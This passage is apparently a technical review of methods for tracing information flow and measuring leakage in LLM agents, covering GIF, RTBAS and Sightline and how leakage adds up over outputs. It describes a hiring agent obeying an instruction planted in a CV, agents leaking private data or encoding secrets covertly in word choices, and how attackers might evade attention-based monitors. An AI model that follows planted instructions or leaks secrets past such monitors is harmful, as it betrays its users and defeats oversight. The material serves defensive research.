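Here I is the identity matrix, det is the determinant, and the λ<sub>i</sub> are the eigenvalues of M. Each eigenvalue measures how sensitive the output is to disturbances in one of d<sub>T</sub> perpendicular directions.

Suppose the span is a single token whose embedding has only two numbers, and the next token is "yes" with probability 50%, "no" with 25% and "maybe" with 25%. Increasing the first number raises the score of "yes" at a rate of 4. Increasing the second number raises the score of "no" at a rate of 1 and lowers that of "maybe" at the same rate. Then

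$$WJ = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The 4 in M is the variance of a quantity that is 4 half the time and 0 otherwise. The 0.5 is the variance of a quantity that is 0 half the time, 1 a quarter of the time and −1 a quarter of the time. With τ = 0.01, the score is ½ log<sub>2</sub>(1.04 × 1.005) = 0.032 bits, and almost 90% of it comes from the first number.

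*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) had already ranked input tokens with such derivatives, and one of its variants also used Fisher information. GIF mainly adds a theorem connecting the score to mutual information.

### What the theorem proves

Štorek and colleagues prove that

$$I(U;Y) \le \text{GIF}(\tau) + o(\tau) \quad \text{as } \tau \to 0,$$

where o(τ) stands for an error that becomes negligible compared with τ as τ shrinks. They assume that the model is smooth near the prompt, so that the error of the approximation Ju grows at most with the square of the size of u. They checked the proof by computer in the language Lean.

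The proof starts from the fact that mutual information is the average divergence of the disturbed output distributions from their mean. Replacing that mean with the undisturbed distribution p can only increase the average divergence. For small noise, the new average is (τ/2) × tr M nats, where tr M is the sum of M's eigenvalues. The score differs from this value only by terms of order τ².

For very small noise, the two sides of the inequality have the same leading term, so the score is close to the true value. For larger noise, the score can be too high or too low. With τ = 1,000, the three-token example scores 10.5 bits, although a choice among three tokens can carry at most 1.58 bits.

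### Making it affordable

Computing M exactly takes one backward pass through the model for every number in the hidden state, so a single output token needs 2,880 passes for GPT-OSS-120B and 5,376 for Gemma 4 31B. The software therefore estimates tr M instead, which the paper calls the influence. Since ln(1 + x) is never more than x, (τ/2) × tr M is at least as large as the score, and the two nearly agree when τ is small.

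The trace of a matrix M can be estimated without building M. If z is a random vector whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then z<sup>⊤</sup>Mz equals tr M on average. The software computes Jz by a forward pass through the model's derivatives, multiplies the result by W, F and W<sup>⊤</sup>, and applies J<sup>⊤</sup> with one backward pass. In the small example, z = (1, −1) gives 4 + 0.5 = 4.5, the exact trace, which converts to 0.0325 bits instead of 0.0319.

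Štorek and colleagues use a refined version of this method called Hutch++. To come within a fraction ε of the true trace with probability 1 − δ, it needs at most 2 + 4/(ε√δ) products of M with a vector, or 181 for an error of 10% at 95% confidence. They argue that far fewer are enough to rank input tokens by influence. On 150 tokens from tool calls, the setting that used the least computation produced almost the same ranking as the exact computation, with a rank correlation of 0.957, and the one that used the most reached 0.988. The sizes of the scores were much less accurate, with a relative error of 63% at the first setting and 36% at the second.

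### What the bits mean

In the paper's main example, an agent screens job applicants, and its system prompt tells it to recommend only people with at least five years of experience in Python and machine learning. One CV contains an instruction to recommend the candidate anyway, at a salary of $200,000, and the agent obeys. GIF estimates that 82 bits flowed into the recommendation from the injected instruction, 27 bits from the system prompt and 16 bits from the remaining text.

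These numbers describe how visible small disturbances of the three regions would be in the recommendation. They don't measure how much anyone learns about a secret, because the calculation contains no prior. If an observer already knows the hiring criteria, the recommendation leaks 0 bits about them. But GIF's score for the system prompt is 27 bits whatever the observer knows.

The scores also depend on τ, which the paper doesn't state for this example. For small noise, doubling τ doubles every score. A longer region also tends to score higher, because it has more numbers to disturb. The scores support the conclusion that the injected instruction affected the recommendation more than the criteria did. They don't show that the output could reveal a nine-digit number, even though the 82 bits exceed the 29.9 bits in such a number.

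### Confident answers

In the November 2026 paper on *Sightline*, a tool that reads a model's attention weights instead, Xu and colleagues prove that GIF's score can be close to zero even for the input that decides the answer. If p<sub>max</sub> is the probability of the most likely next token, then

$$\operatorname{tr} M \le 2\,(1 - p_{\max})\, \lVert WJ \rVert^2,$$

where ‖WJ‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries of WJ. When the model is almost certain of the next token, 1 − p<sub>max</sub> is tiny, and the influence of every input is tiny too unless the derivatives are enormous. This happens because F measures variance, and there is hardly any variance when one token has nearly all the probability.

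Their example has a single input number u and two possible tokens, here "yes" and "no". The score of "yes" is βu and the score of "no" is always 0. With u = 1, the model answers "yes" with probability σ(β) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−β</sup>), and with u = −1 it answers "no" with the same probability. The influence at either value is

$$\operatorname{tr} M = \beta^2\, \sigma(\beta)\, \sigma(-\beta).$$

For β = 20, that is 8.2 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, yet changing u from 1 to −1 flips the answer. If u is a secret that is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the answer reveals it almost perfectly, and the leak is less than 10<sup>−7</sup> bits short of 1 bit.

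| β | Probability of the favoured answer | Influence | Leakage of the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.16 bits |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.47 bits |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.17 | 0.94 bits |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.0045 | 0.999 bits |
| 20 | 99.9999998% | 0.00000082 | 1.000 bits |

As β increases, leakage keeps rising, but the influence rises and then falls sharply. The last row corresponds to an assistant that reliably opens its emails with "Hi" for an even access code and "Hello" for an odd one. Lowering the sampling temperature has the same effect as raising β, because the software divides all scores by the temperature. At a temperature of zero, the influence is zero, even though an agent with no randomness can reveal its entire secret.

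None of this contradicts GIF's theorem, which fixes the prompt and lets the noise shrink. With β = 20 and τ = 0.0001, the noise moves u by about 0.01, far too little to flip the answer, and the score is within about 2% of the true mutual information. With τ = 0.01, the true value is about seven times the score, though both are tiny. With τ = 1, the noise flips the answer about 16% of the time, so the true value is about 0.58 bits, while the score is 0.0000006 bits. The theorem's o(τ) term accounts for the whole difference. The theorem gives no threshold for τ below which this term is negligible, and in this example the threshold falls as β grows. Xu and colleagues accept the theorem and build one of their results on its Lean proof.

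Researchers had already found the same problem in tools that explain a model's decisions. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) reported it in image classifiers. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) showed that the softmax function contributes a factor S(1 − S), where S is the probability of the predicted class, and that this factor approaches 0 as S approaches 1. One remedy is to differentiate the pre-softmax score instead, as *GAUGE* (2026) does for classifiers. In the example above, the derivative of the "yes" score is 20 for every value of u.

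But that derivative doesn't measure information, because it would still be 20 if the scores of "yes" and "no" rose equally and the probabilities never changed. The 2016 paper also found that the scores can level off even before the softmax. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes that every purely local method is vulnerable.

### From one point to a real secret

The possible values of a real secret are discrete. For example, the codes 47 and 48 have embeddings a fixed distance apart, and the slope of the model's output at 47 doesn't determine the output at 48. A sensitivity score at one value therefore can't bound the leakage without further assumptions about how the output changes between embeddings.

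Averaging over many points removes part of the problem. *Nonlinear Bayesian optimal experimental design using logarithmic Sobolev inequalities* (2024) bounds mutual information by a squared derivative, averaged over all values of the two variables. Applied to GIF's Gaussian noise, an inequality of this kind gives

$$I(U;Y) \le \frac{\tau}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{tr} M(x_T + U)\big] \text{ nats}$$

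for noise of any size, where x<sub>T</sub> stands for the span's original numbers and M(x<sub>T</sub> + U) is the matrix at the disturbed prompt. In the example with β = 20 and τ = 1, the noise sometimes brings u close to 0, where the influence is 100, and the bound comes to 3.5 bits. That is too loose to be useful, since a choice between two tokens carries at most one bit, but it doesn't miss the flip. This bound requires the influence at many disturbed prompts, and it still describes noise around one text rather than a list of codes. For 100 possible codes, an analyst with access to the weights would do better to compute the probability of the reply under each code.

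The score is also hard to extend from one token to a whole reply. The information in a reply is the sum of what each token adds to the tokens before it, averaged over everything the model might have written up to that point. GIF evaluates each token only after the text the model actually wrote. With Agent B, the scores would be zero throughout the nine replies in ten that don't depend on the code. In the tenth, the agent probably copies the code with near certainty, and the scores could be close to zero there too.

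A small sum of GIF scores is therefore not evidence that a reply leaks little. The scores may still help find the parts of a prompt that matter most, which is how Štorek and colleagues mainly use them.

### RTBAS

For comparison, they tested the attention-based method from *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) for identifying which parts of a conversation a tool call depends on. Attention weights determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. RTBAS multiplies each attention weight by the derivative of the model's prediction loss with respect to that weight. The result approximates how much harder the output would be to predict if the earlier token were masked. A small neural network then takes summary statistics of these values for each region of the conversation and classifies the region as relevant or not. Zhong and colleagues trained the network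 on 40 AgentDojo cases, and it was right 81% of the time on test data. Another version of RTBAS uses an LLM to identify which regions matter.

RTBAS combines the labels of the relevant regions, removes any text in the conversation whose label is more restrictive than the combined one, and has the agent write its tool call from what remains. As with the earlier method of Siddiqui and colleagues, a screening error may spoil the result but can't expose the removed text.

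Zhong and colleagues also wrote 37 tasks in shopping, payments and flight booking, in which the system should ask the user before a tool call discloses private data. Asking whenever the context contained private data led to unnecessary questions in 30% of the tasks. The attention version reduced this to 16% but failed to ask when it should have in 11%. The LLM version asked unnecessarily in 8% and also failed to ask in 11%. When the system had to identify exactly which categories of private data a call would disclose, the attention version was right 57.3% of the time. Assuming that every call disclosed everything was right almost as often, at 56.7%. The LLM version was right 70.0% of the time.

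### Tests on six open models

Štorek and colleagues ran agents built on six open models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, from the Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS families. AgentDojo and MSB, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools, test whether an agent obeys instructions an attacker planted in the data it reads. AgentDAM tests confidentiality. Its agents work in a browser on copies of GitLab, Reddit and a shopping site, and should disclose only the private information that the task requires.

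For each tool call or browser action, GIF ranked the earlier tokens by influence. The measure is the share of the top k tokens that came from text the benchmark marks as planted or private. If the ranking is useful, this share should be higher in runs where the agent broke the rules. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen run where the agent broke the rules has a higher share than a randomly chosen run where it didn't, so 0.5 is chance. The table gives the range of the six-model averages for k between 5 and 50. "Score derivative" is a simpler baseline that ranks tokens by their effect on the score of the generated token.

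| Benchmark | GIF | Score derivative | RTBAS (attention) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (planted instructions) | 0.75–0.91 | 0.73–0.90 | 0.56–0.84 |
| MSB (planted instructions) | 0.84–0.92 | 0.84–0.92 | 0.53–0.76 |
| AgentDAM (private data) | 0.64–0.75 | 0.61–0.74 | 0.54–0.57 |

GIF detects planted instructions well, but its results for private data are considerably weaker. With Gemma 4 31B, its AUROC on AgentDAM never exceeded 0.61. An LLM judge decides whether each AgentDAM run disclosed private information, so a run counts as a leak only if a reader can find that information. The AgentDAM results therefore don't show whether GIF can detect leaks like those in lists of random numbers, where the text never states the secret.

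The score derivative did almost as well as GIF, and these averages differed by at most 0.03. Fisher weighting is essential to the theorem but added little to the ranking.

All of these tests use only the order of the scores, which Štorek and colleagues chose because scores from different methods aren't on a common scale. The results therefore don't show whether a span scored at ten bits leaks ten bits, or even whether it leaks twice as much as a span scored at five bits in another conversation.

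GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, was also asked to identify the influential tokens in a sample of runs. GIF's AUROC was 0.80 for the top 5 tokens and 0.91 for the top 50, compared with 0.73 and 0.87 for GPT-5.5. GIF cost about $16 per model and GPT-5.5 about $148. GPT-5.5 did better than GIF on the runs by Gemma 4 31B.

Influential text can be harmless, so in a further experiment an LLM judge made the final decision. It received the user's task, the proposed action and the one to three most influential passages from private or untrusted sources. On both benchmarks of planted instructions, Qwen 3 8B with three passages matched GPT-5.5 with the full record, and its tokens cost 81 times less. Showing the judge a single passage reduced its token use by 63–73% on these benchmarks, but by only 19–24% on AgentDAM, because the full records there were already short.

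A low score doesn't prove that no information flowed, as one of the paper's case studies illustrates. An agent turned a user's private notes into a public Reddit comment that included a neighbour's name but not the neighbour's address. GIF gave the address a score of zero, while attention attributed 9% of the output to it. Štorek and colleagues describe this as an ability to certify zero flow, but a zero means only that tiny changes to the address's embedding would not have affected the comment. The agent could still have written a different comment if the address had been different.

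### A retest on ordinary programs

Xu and colleagues tested GIF and RTBAS on LLM calls from open-source programs, using four smaller models. The task was to decide whether the output used each input, and they averaged the F1 scores for used and unused inputs. Answering "used" every time scored about 47%. The original GIF scored 47–61%, and 60–68% when they summed its scores over the first 32 output tokens. RTBAS scored 73–74%, so the two methods ranked in the reverse of the order Štorek and colleagues had found. Xu and colleagues were promoting a competing method and had to write their own versions of both, but they gave RTBAS a classifier trained on thousands of labelled examples, which probably helped it.

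GIF's errors fit their objection about confidence. In the fifth of outputs where the models were most certain, GIF's AUROC was 0.63–0.75, compared with 0.83–0.89 for RTBAS. In these outputs, Qwen3-8B gave other tokens less than 1% of the probability on average. When Xu and colleagues set GIF's threshold for this model so that it missed 5% of the used inputs, every miss was in the most confident fifth. That threshold was so low that GIF also flagged 89% of the unused inputs.

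The difference in what the two evaluations compare helps reconcile them. All input tokens share the same matrix F for a given output token, so when the model is confident, their scores shrink together and their order can stay the same. Štorek and colleagues ranked tokens within one prompt, so the shrinking did little harm. Xu and colleagues applied one threshold to scores from thousands of different calls, with varying confidence in the outputs. A leakage limit for an agent would also have to apply one threshold across such calls.

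### Scores from a smaller model

Companies don't publish the weights of most commercial models, so outsiders can't compute GIF for them directly. To test a substitute, Štorek and colleagues took AgentDojo runs by Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS-120B and computed the scores with Qwen 3 0.6B, which is 200 times smaller than GPT-OSS-120B. No measure of the LLM judge's results changed by more than 0.9 percentage points.

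This makes GIF a practical way to find suspicious passages in a closed model's records. The same result makes GIF less convincing as a measure of leakage, because the theorem then covers only the flow through the small model. Even related models can leak very different amounts, as GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 nano did. If a large model leaks its protected number by avoiding it, and the small substitute doesn't avoid it, the substitute's derivatives can't reveal the leak.

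## Reading attention with a calibrated miss rate

Sightline, the tool that Xu and colleagues compared with GIF and RTBAS, reports whether each input to a model call reached the output, rather than giving a score in bits. It comes with a limit on how often it misses an input that reached the output. Software that tracks labels can use the result to drop the labels of unused inputs, which reduces label creep.

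### What counts as reaching the output

A program that calls a model usually has a prompt with gaps, which it fills at run time with inputs such as an email or a calendar. Xu and colleagues count an input as reaching the output if the output visibly reflects its content, for example by copying, rewriting, translating or summarizing it. An input also reaches the output if its content determines a decision, a selection, a computed number, the format or a quantity such as the reply's length. It doesn't reach the output if the model ignored it, couldn't use it, or refused the request.

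If the assistant declines a Friday meeting because of a calendar entry, the calendar has reached the reply, even though the reply contains no words from it. But reach requires that someone who reads the prompt and the reply can see the connection. If an assistant avoids its access code when listing random numbers, a reader can't see that it used the code, so the code would probably count as not having reached the list. Decoders have recovered codes from such lists, so reach can miss a real leak.

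### One pass over a recorded call

Sightline works on a recorded call, which consists of the full prompt and the output the model actually produced. It runs the model once over both and records the attention weights. For each position in the text, an attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over that position and the earlier ones, and mixes their contents in those proportions. For every head and every position t that predicts an output token, Sightline adds up the weights on the input's tokens,

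$$m_t(S) = \sum_{i \in S} a_{ti},$$

where a<sub>ti</sub> is the weight that position t gives to position i, and S is the set of positions that the input occupies.

For each head, it then computes three numbers on a logarithmic scale: the average of m<sub>t</sub> over the output, the highest value of m<sub>t</sub>, and the average as a share of the head's attention to the whole prompt. The highest value helps with short decisions, where the model may draw strongly on an input at just one token. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers with 32 heads each, so this gives 3,456 numbers per input.

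A logistic regression combines these numbers into one score, using weights learned from labelled examples. In one of the paper's examples, a query that determines a short, confident decision scores +5.7, while a delimiter that the model attends to but doesn't use in its output scores −6.7. The method needs a separate weight for each head, since averaging the heads within each layer lowered its F1 score by 7 to 14 points. One call takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds.

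### What attention proves

In a standard transformer, the architecture of most LLMs, every operation except attention handles each position separately. Information from the calendar can therefore only get to the reply's positions through attention. Xu and colleagues turn this into a bound for small changes. A head's output at position t is a weighted sum of contributions from earlier positions. A small change at position s alters that position's contribution, which enters the sum with weight a<sub>ts</sub>. It also alters the weight itself, and the softmax function makes this second effect proportional to a<sub>ts</sub> as well. So

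$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial o_t}{\partial h_s} \right\rVert \le a_{ts}\, c_{ts},$$

where o<sub>t</sub> is the head's output, h<sub>s</sub> is what the head reads at position s, and c<sub>ts</sub> depends on the model's weights and the text. Applying the bound layer by layer shows that if no chain of attention connects an input to an output position, small changes to the input have no effect there. The researchers checked this proof and their others in Lean.

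A chain can pass through intermediate positions, but Sightline measures only the direct link. On Qwen3-8B, the direct link carried a median of 71% of the effect of removing an input, and adding two-step chains didn't improve accuracy.

The theorem alone can hardly clear any input, because models attend at least a little to nearly everything. A cutoff on the amount of attention can't safely clear inputs either, partly because heavy attention doesn't prove use. In one of the paper's examples, a head gives one input a weight of 0.6 and another 0.4, and a second head subtracts exactly what the first head took from the first input. Every head gives the first input at least as much attention as the second, yet only the second affects the output. No score that always rises with attention can keep the second input and drop the first. Sightline's classifier can, because it can give a head a negative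 weight. When the researchers made the score rise with attention in every head, its AUROC on development data fell from 96.5% to about 92%. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) had already found that very different attention patterns could lead a text classifier to almost the same prediction.

Second, faint attention to an input doesn't prove that the output leaks nothing about it, because the input's content affects how much attention it receives. For example, a head might attend fully to a calendar entry if it is a job interview, and elsewhere if it isn't. The model writes "busy" in the first case and "free" in the second, so someone who reads "free" still learns that there is no interview. In the paper's version of this case, the attention weight is two billionths, although changing the input would flip the answer. The paper's data contained no case this extreme. On Qwen3-8B, every input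 that reached the output received at least 1% of the attention of at least 11 heads.

### The tenth smallest score

Since attention can't settle the matter for an individual input, the guarantee has to be statistical. It comes from conformal prediction, a method for turning any score into a decision with a known error rate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains that the guarantee holds even if the score is poor, but that a poor score makes the result less useful. With a poor score, Sightline would have to keep nearly every label.

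Suppose the calibration data come from 999 clusters. In Sightline's main evaluation, a cluster is a repository family, meaning a software project and its copies. From each cluster, the analyst draws one call in which some input reached the output, and then one such input. That gives 999 scores of true flows. For a miss rate α and n clusters, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, with

$$k = \lfloor \alpha (n+1) \rfloor = \lfloor 0.01 \times 1000 \rfloor = 10.$$

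Sightline keeps the label of every input whose score is at least the tenth smallest, and drops the other labels. If a thousandth cluster is of the same kind as the others, a true flow from it is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks. Sightline misses that flow only if it ranks among the ten lowest, which has a probability of 10/1,000, or 1%. With fewer than 99 clusters, k is zero and Sightline can't drop any labels.

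The scores must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. Several flows from the same program usually aren't, because they share a prompt template and Sightline tends to miss them together. Drawing one flow per cluster avoids the problem. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) developed this approach for data such as repeated measurements on the same patients.

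The 1% miss rate is an average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set may give a worse threshold. According to a formula that Angelopoulos and Bates present, using the tenth smallest of 999 scores as the threshold gives a true miss rate above 1% about 46% of the time, though rarely far above. Reducing that risk to 10% or less requires using the sixth smallest score instead.

The miss rate is also an average over calls. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a method that satisfies a 90% guarantee by always being right for 90% of people and always wrong for the other 10%. Sightline's errors are uneven too. When the researchers set it to miss 5% of true flows on Qwen3-8B, it missed 10.1% in the fifth of outputs where the model was most confident. Setting a separate threshold for each fifth, with a target of 1%, kept the miss rate below 1% in all of them. Similarly, a defender who is mainly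 worried about medical letters would need a calibration set of medical letters, with at least 99 clusters for a 1% miss rate.

### New applications and attackers

A threshold calibrated on one kind of program may not hold for another. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) bounds the resulting increase in the miss rate by how far the two distributions differ, but a defender seldom knows that distance. Attention patterns can differ a great deal between applications. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) tested Attention Tracker, which detects planted instructions by a drop in the model's attention to the user's task. Its developers had reported that it works across datasets without retraining, but on AgentDojo, where tools return long, structured text, it performed close to chance for most model families.

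An attacker can also break exchangeability on purpose. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated language models on multiple-choice questions so that the answers each model kept included the right one 90% of the time. When they added a fabricated conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer, the rate fell to 74%, although the questions hadn't changed. For a combination of four models, it fell from 87% to 47% on a group of low-confidence questions, while the overall rate was still 76%. A defender who monitored only the overall rate would have underestimated the problem. Similarly, an attacker who can email an agent may change how the model attends to the calendar without changing the calendar.

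Such an attack on Sightline might be difficult. *AttnTrace* (2025), which also uses attention to trace outputs back to inputs, found it hard to optimise malicious texts that steer a model while receiving little enough attention to escape the tool. Defenders can also calibrate on attacked data. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) proves that this restores the guarantee if they know how the attack works and can generate examples of it. The paper's exact guarantee against an attacker who adapts to the detector requires a score that the attacker's changes can't affect. Attention scores don't meet this requirement, since any text in the context can draw attention away from the rest.

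### Results on unseen programs

Xu and colleagues trained Sightline on one collection of open-source programs and tested it on another. The test used 4,918 input-output pairs from 2,103 repository families for each of four small open models. Sightline's F1 score, averaged over used and unused inputs, was 81–87% across the four models, compared with 79–81% for the best competing method on each.

The table gives the share of unnecessary labels, which the paper calls spurious flows, that each method removes at a miss rate of 1%.

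| Model | Sightline | Best competing method | Sightline, calibrated on the other collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6% | 29.4% | 56.2% |
| Granite 4.2 3B | 58.5% | 22.4% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 61.6% | 37.7% | 60.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 43.9% | 26.8% | 43.8% |

Only 4 of Nemotron's 42 layers use attention. Half of its layers use a different mechanism that also moves information between positions, so the theorem doesn't cover all the information flow in the model.

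Since only 12–14% of inputs are unused, even a good result removes few labels overall. Of 1,000 inputs, about 130 would carry their labels unnecessarily. Sightline would correctly drop about 80 of these labels, and wrongly drop about 9 of the other 870. Roughly one dropped label in ten would therefore be a mistake. (This is approximate, because the 1% applies to flows drawn by family rather than to all inputs equally.)

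The last column uses only 152 to 155 calibration families, so the threshold is the lowest score among them. The miss rate was still about 1%, which suggests that Sightline transfers reasonably well between collections of open-source programs.

### The same fact in two places

Several competing methods test an input by removing it and checking whether the recorded output becomes less likely. This fails when the same content appears twice. Suppose Keller's interview is in the calendar and also in an email that the assistant has read. If either is removed, the assistant can still read about the interview in the other, so neither test detects any influence, although the reply depends on the interview. NeuroTaint's counterfactual test can make the same mistake, because it replaces the text of one source and leaves the other in place.

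Xu and colleagues tested this by adding two copies of an input to a prompt, along with an unrelated passage. Each method had to score the original input above the unrelated passage. Simple removal had an AUROC of 93–97% without the copies and 54–69% with them. ContextCite, which removes random combinations of inputs, did better, at 65–90%, and Sightline scored 99–100%.

Removing a secret works if the removal covers every copy. The channel table avoids the problem of missed copies because each row changes the secret and every copy of it that the agent could read. An experimenter who swaps one access code for another therefore has to swap it in every file and message the agent could read.

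### Closed models and agents

Like GIF, Sightline can substitute an open model for a closed one by running the open model over the closed model's recorded prompt and output. To test this, the researchers treated each of their four models as closed in turn. Qwen3-8B's readings of the other three had F1 scores of 83–85%, about as good as those models' readings of themselves. This probably works because reach is visible in the text, so a different model can detect it. As with GIF, though, the substitute can miss a trace that only the original model leaves. The test included no large commercial models.

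Xu and colleagues replayed tool calls by a Qwen3-8B agent under attack on AgentDojo. They kept the classifier trained on ordinary programs and recalibrated only the threshold, treating each episode as a cluster. About 85 of the 106 episodes were available for each calibration, which is too few for a 1% miss rate, and the target was 5%. Sightline removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels and missed 3.9% of true flows. AttnTrace removed 38.3% of the unnecessary labels, and no other method removed more than 15.7%.

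A policy that blocks consequential calls with untrusted labels stopped all 34 attack calls. With so few calls, the true share that gets through could still be as high as 8%. Sightline's AUROC was 85% here, compared with 93–97% on ordinary programs. The policy test concerned untrusted data rather than private data, so it gives only indirect evidence about confidentiality.

### Where the labels came from

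Every miss rate above except the theoretical ones depends on labels marking which inputs reached the output. Three LLMs from different companies (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1) produced these labels. Each read the prompt, the input and the output, and gave its own verdict. They then saw each other's verdicts and reasons for up to three rounds, and the majority verdict became the label.

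The procedure comes from the researchers' earlier work on PRISM. Before any discussion, the three models' agreement was 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.74 on 200 pairs that two of the researchers also labelled. Xu and colleagues found similar values for PRISM (0.77 and 0.72). This shows that people and models apply the definition in much the same way, but they could still miss some influences.

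The inputs were also partly artificial. The researchers couldn't record what real users had typed, so they had an LLM generate values based on the surrounding code. Three of the researchers judged 95 of 100 such values plausible, and using other models to generate them changed only 2–4% of the labels.

Two checks depend less on the labellers' judgement. In the first, the researchers planted unique names, numbers and links in prompts, and 476 outputs repeated them word for word. Sightline detected all 476, but verbatim copies are the easiest flows to find, and text matching would also have caught them. In the second, they replaced inputs with several other values and generated new outputs, which is closer to comparing rows of the channel table. For 84 inputs labelled as having reached a confident output, one replacement left the output unchanged but another altered it, so testing a single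 replacement is not enough to rule out a flow. Sightline detected 79.8% of these 84 inputs, ContextCite 61.9% and simple removal 46.4%.

A 1% miss rate means missing 1% of the flows that the LLM labellers recognised. An influence they can't see in a single output never enters the calibration set, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. For example, if Sightline dropped the access code's label from a list of numbers chosen to avoid the code, the evaluation would probably count this as a success.

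### Which inputs, but not how much

Sightline reports which inputs reached an output, not how much information they contributed. If an assistant copies the whole calendar into an email, or only uses it to choose between "Hi" and "Hello", Sightline reports that the calendar reached the email. The classifier's score doesn't measure the amount either. It reflects confidence that the input reached the output, so an obvious one-bit decision can score higher than a long but loose summary.

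Sightline could still help an analyst choose which documents to measure for the amount leaked. This is an inference, since Xu and colleagues don't test Sightline in combination with such measurements. Suppose an agent has 30 private documents in its context. Estimating the leakage from each would require a list of alternative values and many model runs. If Sightline flags four documents as having reached the reply, the analyst could measure only those four.

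The harm from a miss would then depend on the secret. Suppose an agent's replies would always reveal the nine-digit number, and the analyst blocks every reply in which Sightline detects it. If Sightline misses 1%, an observer learns the number one time in a hundred instead of guessing it one time in a billion, which is a min-entropy leakage of 23 bits. For a secret this valuable, the analyst should measure the leakage even when Sightline detects no flow.

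## How leakage adds up over steps and between agents

Most of the measurements so far cover a single reply or tool call. An agent produces many of these in one task, and it may pass results to other agents that hold their own secrets. An observer who sees several outputs can combine them, so a defender needs to know how the leakage from each output relates to the total.

### Adding bits over successive outputs

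For mutual information, the relation is exact. If an observer sees outputs Y<sub>1</sub> to Y<sub>n</sub> that depend on a secret X, the chain rule says that

$$I(X;Y_1,\dots,Y_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(X;Y_i \mid Y_1,\dots,Y_{i-1}).$$

Each term is the information that one output adds for an observer who already has the earlier ones, so a second copy of the same email adds nothing.

For capacity there is an upper limit. Esposito, Gastpar and Issa (2019), in *A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage*, study analysts who query the same dataset repeatedly and choose each query in light of the earlier results. They prove that if output i can leak at most k<sub>i</sub> bits whatever the earlier outputs were, all the outputs together leak at most the sum of the k<sub>i</sub>. For two outputs y and z, the proof compares sums of column maxima, whose logarithm is the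 min-capacity:

$$\sum_{y,z} \max_x P(y \mid x)\,P(z \mid x,y) \;\le\; \sum_y \max_x P(y \mid x) \sum_z \max_x P(z \mid x,y) \;\le\; 2^{k_1} \cdot 2^{k_2}.$$

A yes-or-no answer can leak at most one bit. Ten answers can therefore multiply an observer's chance of guessing the nine-digit number by at most 1,024, from one in a billion to about one in a million. Thirty answers are enough to identify the number if the observer asks each time whether it lies in the lower half of the remaining range. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, cite a real attack that accumulated small amounts of information from the timing of encrypted keystrokes, reducing the search for a password by a factor of at least 250, or about 8 bits.

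The sum can also be far too high, because outputs often repeat the same information. Agent A, which always reveals the first digit of the two-digit code, leaks 3.32 bits however many outputs the observer sees. Agent B reveals the whole code in a random tenth of its runs. After one run, an observer has almost the same chance of guessing the code with either agent. After ten independent runs with the same code, an observer of B has a 65% chance of knowing the code, while an observer of A still has a 10% chance of guessing it. *Strong Asymptotic Composition Theorems for Mutual Information Measures* (2020) analyses repeated independent observations of this kind and proves how fast the total leakage approaches its final value.

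Min-entropy leakage for a fixed prior doesn't obey the sum rule. In the meeting example, a colleague's best guess is "no interview" whichever day the assistant offers, so one reply has a min-entropy leakage of zero about that fact. Suppose the colleague asks four times in separate sessions and the replies vary independently. If two replies offer an earlier day and two offer the following week, the probability of an interview rises to 60%, and the best guess changes to "interview". Averaged over all possible sets of four replies, the chance of a correct guess rises from 75% to 78%, so the four replies together leak 0.06 bits. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) derives upper bounds for such cases. The capacity limit also applies, so four replies with a capacity of 0.77 bits each can leak at most 3.1 bits.

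### Messages that are harmless only on their own

Suppose an agent with the two-digit code sends a random number from 00 to 99, and later sends the last two digits of that number plus the code. If the code is 47 and the random number is 85, the second message is 32. Whatever the code is, each message on its own is equally likely to be any of the 100 values, so it has zero leakage by every measure. Anyone who has both messages can find the code by subtracting the first from the second and adding 100 if the result is negative.

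The chain rule gives the right total, 0 + 6.64 bits, because its second term measures the leakage to an observer who already has the random number. A defender who measures the two messages separately and adds the results gets zero. The capacity limit avoids this error because the limit for each output must hold for every possible earlier output. Once the random number is fixed at 85, the second message can take 100 values, one for each code, so its capacity is 6.64 bits.

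Ordinary messages can combine like this without anyone intending it. Suppose a company has 100 employees with randomly assigned staff numbers. One agent tells someone that employee 62 has asked for time off for a job interview. Another agent, which manages the staff directory, tells the same person that number 62 belongs to Anna Keller. Either message alone gives the recipient no information about who has the interview.

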